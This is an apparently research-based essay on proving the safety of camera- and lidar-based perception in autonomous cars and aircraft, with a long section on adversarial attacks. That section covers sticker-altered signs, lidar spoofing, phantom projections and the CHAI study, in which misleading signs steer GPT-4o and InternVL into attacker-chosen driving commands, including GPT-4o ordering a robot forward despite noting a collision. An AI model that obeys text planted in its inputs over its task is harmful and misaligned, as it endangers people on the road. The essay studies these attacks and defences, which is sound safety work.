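In the middle of the lane, the network's estimate can be wrong by up to 1.4 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, the network must not estimate that the car is left of the middle, because the controller would then steer further right. A single error limit for every position would miss this difference. If every estimate meets the contract, a car that starts a step within 0.7 metres of the middle is still within 0.7 metres after it, so "the offset is at most 0.7 metres" is an inductive invariant.

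This contract avoids the specification problem because it is not stated in terms of pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the general definition. A contract M assigns each true state x a set of outputs M(x), which must contain whatever the real network outputs in that state. This must hold over at least part of the relevant environment, such as dry roads in daylight. The contract guarantees nothing outside that part.

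The third step still requires a claim about all images. Mitra told Quanta that his team can prove the system safe if the errors stay within bounds, and then give a "statistical guarantee" of whether a given network meets those bounds. If 30,000 randomly chosen images produce no violation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most one image in 10,000 violates the contract. At ten images a second, that still allows 3.6 violations an hour. One bad estimate may do no harm, but it breaks the induction, so the result is no longer a proof that the car always stays in its lane.

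Contracts suit quantities such as distance and angle better than detection, because a network that misses a pedestrian produces no estimate whose error can be bounded. A contract could require every pedestrian within 40 metres to appear in the car's list of detected objects, with a position error of at most half a metre. Engineers could test this with people whose positions they had measured, but they would have to decide which people, clothes and poses to include.

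Another problem is that, while driving, the car has only the estimate and not its true position. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore works in the other direction, from an estimate to the error it might contain. In the lane example, an estimate of 1 metre to the right means the car could be anywhere from 0.2 metres left of the middle to 0.7 metres right, and the controller can plan for that whole range. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* begins similarly, by finding the states that could have produced the estimate.

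Mitra's group has built contracts from data for lane keeping and aircraft landing. Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu said uncertainty in the estimates was one of the biggest challenges. If engineers overlook a cause of error when they build a contract, the safety proof will cover the wrong range.

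### An aircraft on a runway

The most thoroughly studied example of a camera inside a safety proof comes from aviation. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, or G(|p| ≤ 1.5), where p is its sideways position.

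This task is much easier than driving a car because there is no other traffic, the aircraft moves at a steady 5 m/s in the later models, and two numbers describe its state. In the 2020 study, a team at Berkeley looked for violations by simulating 30-second runs from different starting positions.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that local robustness isn't enough to show that Boeing's requirement is met. Each steering command changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can add up over many images. They searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make the system fail. Their method found more plausible failures than the methods they compared it with, but such a search can't prove that no failures exist.

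A proof needs a model of which image the camera produces from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) calls the lack of such a model a central challenge, and uses camera geometry to calculate how a runway looks to a landing aircraft. This turns the question about the whole system into several robustness questions that existing tools can handle. Geometry can predict where the edges of the runway appear in an image, but glare on wet tarmac is much harder to calculate.

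Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a second neural network to generate the controller's input images. This network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a picture of the runway. Joining it to the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A verification tool can then try to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, for every position and every setting of the generator.

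Later studies vary this idea. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reduces TaxiNet's output to one of a few positions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a generator that produces exactly one image for each state, and splits the calculation to keep the reachable sets small. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers TaxiNet and a system that estimates a distance from a video frame and passes the estimate to a learned controller.

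These proofs cover all images the generator can produce, not all images the camera could take. If a real runway has a patch of new tarmac that the generator never draws, the theorem doesn't cover it. The generator's errors can also produce false counterexamples. In the competition's vehicle-distance problems, which also use a generator, the best tools found counterexamples in 12 of 21 cases. Some of these may be faults in the network that estimates the distance, but in others the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

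On a public road, the generator would have to produce every kind of pedestrian in every kind of light. Checking that it does raises the problem of defining a pedestrian again.

### Steering directly from the camera

Engineers train end-to-end driving systems as a whole to turn sensor readings into driving commands or plans. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified small networks of this kind that control only the steering of a simulated car travelling at 20 mph. They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLU neurons.

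Instead of allowing every pixel to change separately, they took two simulated images from the same spot, one clear and one in fog, and blended them:

x(s) = clear image + s × (fog image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The tool then has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and uses bound propagation to calculate how far the steering could move from the network's output for the clear image.

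The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. By the team's calculation, a steady steering error of 0.84 degrees uses this up in 1.85 seconds, the time they assume an error lasts. They certify a network if its steering error, averaged over the whole route, can't exceed that limit, even if s differs from place to place. The table compares the certificates with simulated drives, leaving out clear conditions, where the certificate is trivial:

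| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
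| Arterial, trained in all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

All five certified cases stayed in lane, though the one on the arterial used the whole 0.67 metres. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because the team chose the 1.85 seconds to fit the drives on that road. They then used the same value on the arterial.

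For the two cases that passed the drives without a certificate, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog and darkness, varying along the road, that push the average error about 20% over the limit. Their simulator can't produce such patterns because it applies the same fog everywhere, but real fog comes in patches, so the missing certificates aren't simply false alarms.

The certificate limits the average steering error, so it doesn't prove that the car always stays in its lane. The arterial calculation uses 133 points along the route. If the steering were off by ten times the limit at ten neighbouring points and perfect elsewhere, the average would be 0.75 of the limit and the network would pass, even though the car would leave its lane in less than a second. The team first tried using the worst single image instead of the average, but this rejected networks that drove well.

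Ghalan and colleagues' own results show that an average error below the limit doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. On the arterial, the car running the network trained in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in both fog and low sun, although the average error at full strength was only 0.69 and 0.37 of the limit, respectively. They attribute these failures to intermediate strengths, where the error does exceed the limit. But the laps took place at full strength, so an error at 41% fog can't have caused them. Whether the car would also leave its lane in 41% fog is a separate question, which they plan to test in simulation.

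The researchers first tried to create fog with a standard formula, but they abandoned that approach. The formula's fog matched the simulator's reasonably well, yet the network reacted to it far more strongly. This matters for TaxiNet as well, because it shows that a generator can produce convincing images and still be a poor guide to how a network will steer.

### Larger driving models

Many recent end-to-end systems keep some internal structure. The survey by Guan and colleagues includes systems that predict which areas of the road are occupied, which at least gives engineers a physical quantity to specify in a perception contract. The survey lists runtime safety assurance and the validation of learned world models as open challenges. The TaxiNet proofs depend on such models to replace the camera.

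Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text from the web, can recognise unusual situations that ordinary driving software has never encountered. Some driving systems use them to set a speed or choose a plan, and others use them to produce the car's path directly. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several such designs and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

The word "verifiable" can be misleading here. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that states its intended manoeuvre in words. Fixed rules then check whether the path it generates matches. This check is useful for catching mismatches between the two, but it doesn't test whether the manoeuvre is safe. A model that fails to detect a pedestrian, states that it will keep its speed and then does so would pass. Even the smaller version has 2 billion parameters, more than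 14 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition.

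## Do adversarial inputs defeat the guarantee?

An adversarial input is something a person places in the scene, or sends to a sensor, to make perception fail, such as a sticker on a road sign or a laser pulse that a lidar mistakes for an echo. Such an input may be so unusual that no fleet would ever encounter it by chance, but an attacker can look for it. If one image in a trillion causes a crash, the crash rate hardly changes, but a "for all" claim is false if even one such image exists.

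### Worst case and average

Suppose the cars in a fleet pass 10 million stop signs a day and miss one. Someone then alters the sign at a junction that 2,000 of these cars pass each day, and all 2,000 miss it. The fleet's miss rate is now about 0.02%, which still looks excellent, but the miss rate at that junction is 100%.

Failure rates measured in ordinary traffic can't predict how often adversarial inputs will cause failures. The rule of three assumes the car will keep failing at the same rate, and conformal prediction assumes new scenes are of the same kind as the recorded ones. A perception contract tested on 30,000 random images has the same weakness, because an attacker doesn't choose images at random.

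A proof that covers every possible image would also cover adversarial images, because it holds regardless of who chose the image. But no one has such a proof for a road camera.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explained why more testing doesn't fill the gap. Finding n inputs that make a network fail shows that at least n such inputs exist, but security requires knowing that there are at most n. A network that withstands one quick method of generating attacks may still fail against a slower, more thorough one. They concluded that researchers should verify networks but at the time only knew how to test them.

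### Early attacks

The best-known example is a stop sign that Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered with stickers, in work they published at a conference in 2018. A network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, as Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) reported. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this was a stationary laboratory test. It tested a sign classifier, so no car drove through a stop sign.

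Tests on cars soon followed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-reading system in a car on the road. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent found a weakness in how Tesla's Autopilot recognised lanes while steering, according to Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes how a team at Ben-Gurion University made Tesla's driver-assistance system stop the car by briefly projecting images of signs or pedestrians, and later by inserting a few frames of a road sign into a billboard video.

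Lidar is vulnerable too, because it measures distance from returning light and an attacker can send their own light. Cao and colleagues created false obstacles this way in an early study. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, lists the attack as tested on Baidu's Apollo driving software and records no road conditions for it.

### Stop signs and production cars

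Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and tried them on four popular car models, driven at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign.

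The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from one car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic networks. But each combination was run only three times, so an attack that works 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in every run, and one that works 63% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing in every run.

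The study tested whole cars but measured only the display, so it doesn't show that any car drove through a stop sign or broke a safety rule.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four models keep detected signs in memory. After the car had detected a sign for one second, they hid the sign and waited a minute, and the car still treated it as present until it had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it (an "always" condition in temporal logic), whereas an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign has to succeed only once (an "eventually" condition).

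Suppose an attack works half the time at each moment, and the moments are independent:

| Moments at which the car could detect a sign | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of a fake sign registering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

One of the three hiding methods fooled the network it was designed for in 56.8% of images on average, but in only 10% of images taken from 5 to 10 metres away. When they account for memory, Wang and colleagues calculate that this method would hide the sign from a car 6.6% of the time. They calculate that another method, used against networks it was not designed for, would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and make a fake one appear 64.2% of the time.

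Sign memory probably isn't the main reason the production cars did so well. The one model without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign display, while the model that two attacks fooled has it.

### Can sensors check each other?

An attacker who deceives the camera may leave the radar and lidar unaffected, so comparing sensors is an obvious defence. How much it helps depends on what the car does when they disagree. With two sensors, the options are:

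| The car brakes if | To hide a real object, the attacker must fool | To create a false one, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports an object | both | one |
| both sensors report it | one | both |

Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle protects better against a missed pedestrian than requiring both to agree, but it makes it easier to stop the car for nothing. Neither policy helps if the attacker can fool both sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that Cao and others did this in 2021 with a 3D-printed object that both camera and lidar failed to detect. It also describes a 2022 study by Hallyburton and others in which false lidar signals defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including those that combined lidar with a camera. Both studies also used driving simulators, according to Khan and colleagues, and the 2021 tests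 ran on Apollo.

Many systems feed all the sensor readings into one network, which learns how much to rely on each, instead of comparing separate results from each sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five such algorithms on recorded driving data, with one sensor disturbed at a time. Moderate disturbances to the camera images severely worsened object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms' heavy reliance on the camera.

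Some of the disturbances were ordinary blurring, like the effect of dust on a lens, and none were designed to cause a particular mistake. A determined attacker might therefore do worse damage. But the test covered only a component, with no planner or car, so it can't show whether the errors would cause a crash.

Khan and colleagues found that only 6 of their 48 studies attacked the process of combining sensors. Sixteen proposed combining sensors as a defence, generally without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Most of the studies used recorded data or simulators. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive a lidar outdoors, but only at low speed, in dry weather and with one family of spinning lidars. It leaves the danger of sudden braking on a motorway to future work.

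### Misleading text and learned planners

Vision-language models can read unusual roadworks signs, but this ability also lets a stranger put instructions in front of the car. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed misleading signs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and to the smaller InternVL. In one test, the models chose driving actions from street images that the attack had not been tuned on. In another, they controlled a small robot vehicle with a second robot in its way, so continuing forward was the wrong action.

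| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The figures show how often the model gave the command the attacker wanted. InternVL often gave it even when no sign was present, so the right-hand column overstates the attack's effect on that model. For the robot, Burbano and colleagues took photographs with its camera under different conditions and counted the model's commands. They did not test a full-size car. In a real vehicle, a verified monitor with working sensors could still overrule the command.

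In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then ordered the vehicle forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. GPT-4o made the wrong decision despite correct perception, so a perception contract about positions and distances would not have caught the error.

The weakness extends beyond driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

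Simulated attacks have caused whole driving models to break the rule against collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) placed adversarial patches in scenes from the NAVSIM driving simulator. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Two and four crashes in twelve scenes would give those percentages, so the sample may be tiny. Across all the drives, one of the two planners came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%, while the other collided in at most 3.7%.

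*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words before acting. It used a closed-loop simulator, in which each action changes the model's next input, and successful attacks added about three or four collisions. One of the models often left the road even without an attack. Both papers are good evidence that these planners have no always-hold guarantee of their own, but neither tests a planner inside a verified safety layer.

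### Defences with a guarantee

The robustness proofs in the previous section protect against small changes to an image. If bound propagation shows that no small change alters the image's label, no attacker can alter the label with a change that small. But the proofs only cover slight changes to each pixel, so they don't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

Patch certificates fit stickers better. For one image, the claim is:

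for all positions of a patch up to a given size, for all patterns on it: the label stays correct

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, proves such claims by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of masks chosen so that any patch of the given size lies completely under at least one of them. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If every answer is the same, accept it. It must be right, provided that the network is right whenever the patch is covered.
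2. If the answers differ, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it, one at a time. If the answer never changes, accept it.
3. If no minority answer passes, accept the majority answer.

To certify an image, engineers check in advance that the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong label then can't pass the second step, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. A correct label from a mask that covers the patch always passes, because adding another mask doesn't change it. This reasoning applies whatever pattern is on the patch.

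*CertMask* (2025), which develops a related defence, defines certified robust accuracy as the share of images for which such a proof succeeds. The newest figures for traffic signs come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), which used a standard set of German signs and patches covering 2.4% of the image. The original PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because ordinary networks often misread a partly masked sign. Training the networks on masked images raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced accuracy on unaltered signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

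The better network also shows the difference that Goodfellow and Papernot described. Under one real attack, the defended network still read 85.7% of signs correctly. The attack shows that at least 14.3% of the images can be misread, and the certificates show that at most 40% can. The attack was designed for the undefended network, so a better one might cause an error rate closer to 40%.

A 60% certificate could be useful to a car that remembers signs, because the car needs a certified reading at only one moment during its approach to be sure of detecting a real stop sign. But a single wrong reading could stay in its memory too, and ruling that out requires a certificate at every moment. These certificates also apply to cropped pictures of signs, while a car first has to find the sign in a much larger image.

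Patch size matters too. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture is about 12 cm across, so a poster over the whole sign is far outside the guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that the share of images its method could certify fell almost linearly as patches grew.

### One false detection, step by step

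Suppose an attacker makes a car's lidar report a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead on an empty road. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and its monitor raises the alarm when an obstacle is within 48.5 metres. Perception adds the false vehicle to the list of objects, and the planner finds no safe way to continue. The monitor uses the same list, so it hands control to the backup, which brakes the car to a stop.

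Every proof that the car won't hit anything ahead still holds, because the real road has fewer obstacles than the car's list. A van following at the RSS distance of 29.35 metres can also stop in time, since that proof depends on how hard the car brakes, not why. But if a human driver is only 10 metres behind, takes a second to react and brakes equally hard, she hits the car 2.5 seconds after it starts to brake. Under RSS she is responsible, so the car has still obeyed the rule "never cause a crash", even though the attacker caused this one.

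Hiding a real obstacle is worse. If a stationary lorry is missing from the list, the planner keeps the car at its current speed and the monitor allows it. A ModelPlex model monitor wouldn't help, because the car is moving exactly as its model predicts. The braking theorem remains true, but it assumes the car has the correct distance to the lorry, which it doesn't. When the car hits the lorry, it decelerates at far more than the 8 m/s² that the van's safe distance allows for, so the van loses its guarantee as well.

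| Claim | False vehicle | Hidden lorry |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops before anything in its path | Survives | Fails |
| A van behind at the RSS distance can stop | Survives if the car brakes at 8 m/s² or less | Fails |
| A monitor with the same perception prevents a crash ahead | Survives, with a needless stop | Fails |
| A monitor with its own sensor, which the attacker hasn't fooled, prevents a crash ahead | Survives | Survives |
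| The car eventually reaches its destination | Fails if the attack continues | Fails |

The first column applies when the car brakes in its lane. If it swerved around the false vehicle, its safety would depend on correct information about the next lane.

A single bad reading is rarely enough to cause a crash. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the conditions needed for a collision when an attacker hides an object from lidar. The car must rely mainly on lidar when its sensors disagree, and the attack must work almost continuously on a moving object at close range. Engineers may be able to prevent the collision by blocking any one of these conditions, but a capable attacker will choose a place and time where all of them hold.

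*Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is inadequate for autonomous vehicles. It proposes that the main system supply evidence for each action and that a simple monitor check it. Its developers tested this design on lidar obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a model racing car. The design removes the need to trust the main system's conclusions, but the evidence still comes from sensors whose readings an attacker might manipulate.

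### When someone tampers with a stop sign

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim accepts that attacks can hide stop signs from cars. He replies that nobody blames a human driver when someone maliciously removes a stop sign, and that provable safety doesn't mean other people can't cause harm. The attacker could face charges as serious as attempted murder, and would have to pay for the damage personally because insurance excludes intentional acts. This is consistent with RSS, in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promised only that the car would not be responsible for a crash.

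The reply has some practical merit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less effort and expertise than designing an adversarial sticker. Those attacks also work on human drivers, and people accept that risk.

But altering a sign is different from removing it. Removing a stop sign deprives a human driver and an automated car of the same information. A human can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and a court would probably blame her for driving through. The UN rules compare an automated car with a competent and careful human driver, who would have stopped. Manheim's reply therefore works for attacks that would also deceive a careful person, but much less well for those that deceive only a network.

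Missing the sign doesn't always cause a collision. Under RSS, a car that wrongly calculates that it has priority must still brake or swerve for a lorry it detects crossing its path, if it can do so without causing another crash. The danger is greatest where a building hides the cross traffic until it is too late, which is often why the junction has a stop sign. One commenter on Manheim's post asked whether a car should identify such a junction as risky even without a sign.

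The same commenter asked who is at fault if a saboteur pours oil on the road, or if the oil spills from an overturned truck. A court could apply a rule that excused the car only for sabotage, but a planner could not, because the road is equally slippery in both cases and no sensor can measure why the oil is there.

Accepting Manheim's reply means adding "nobody tampers with the signs or sensors" to the environment assumptions. Engineers can measure how often vans brake hard, but past tampering is a poor guide to future tampering, because someone who discovers a new attack can use it the next day. An attack that works on one car may also work on every car with the same software. Punishment deters some attackers, but another commenter noted that it works because people care about fines and jail, and would not deter someone who could release harmful AI agents anonymously.
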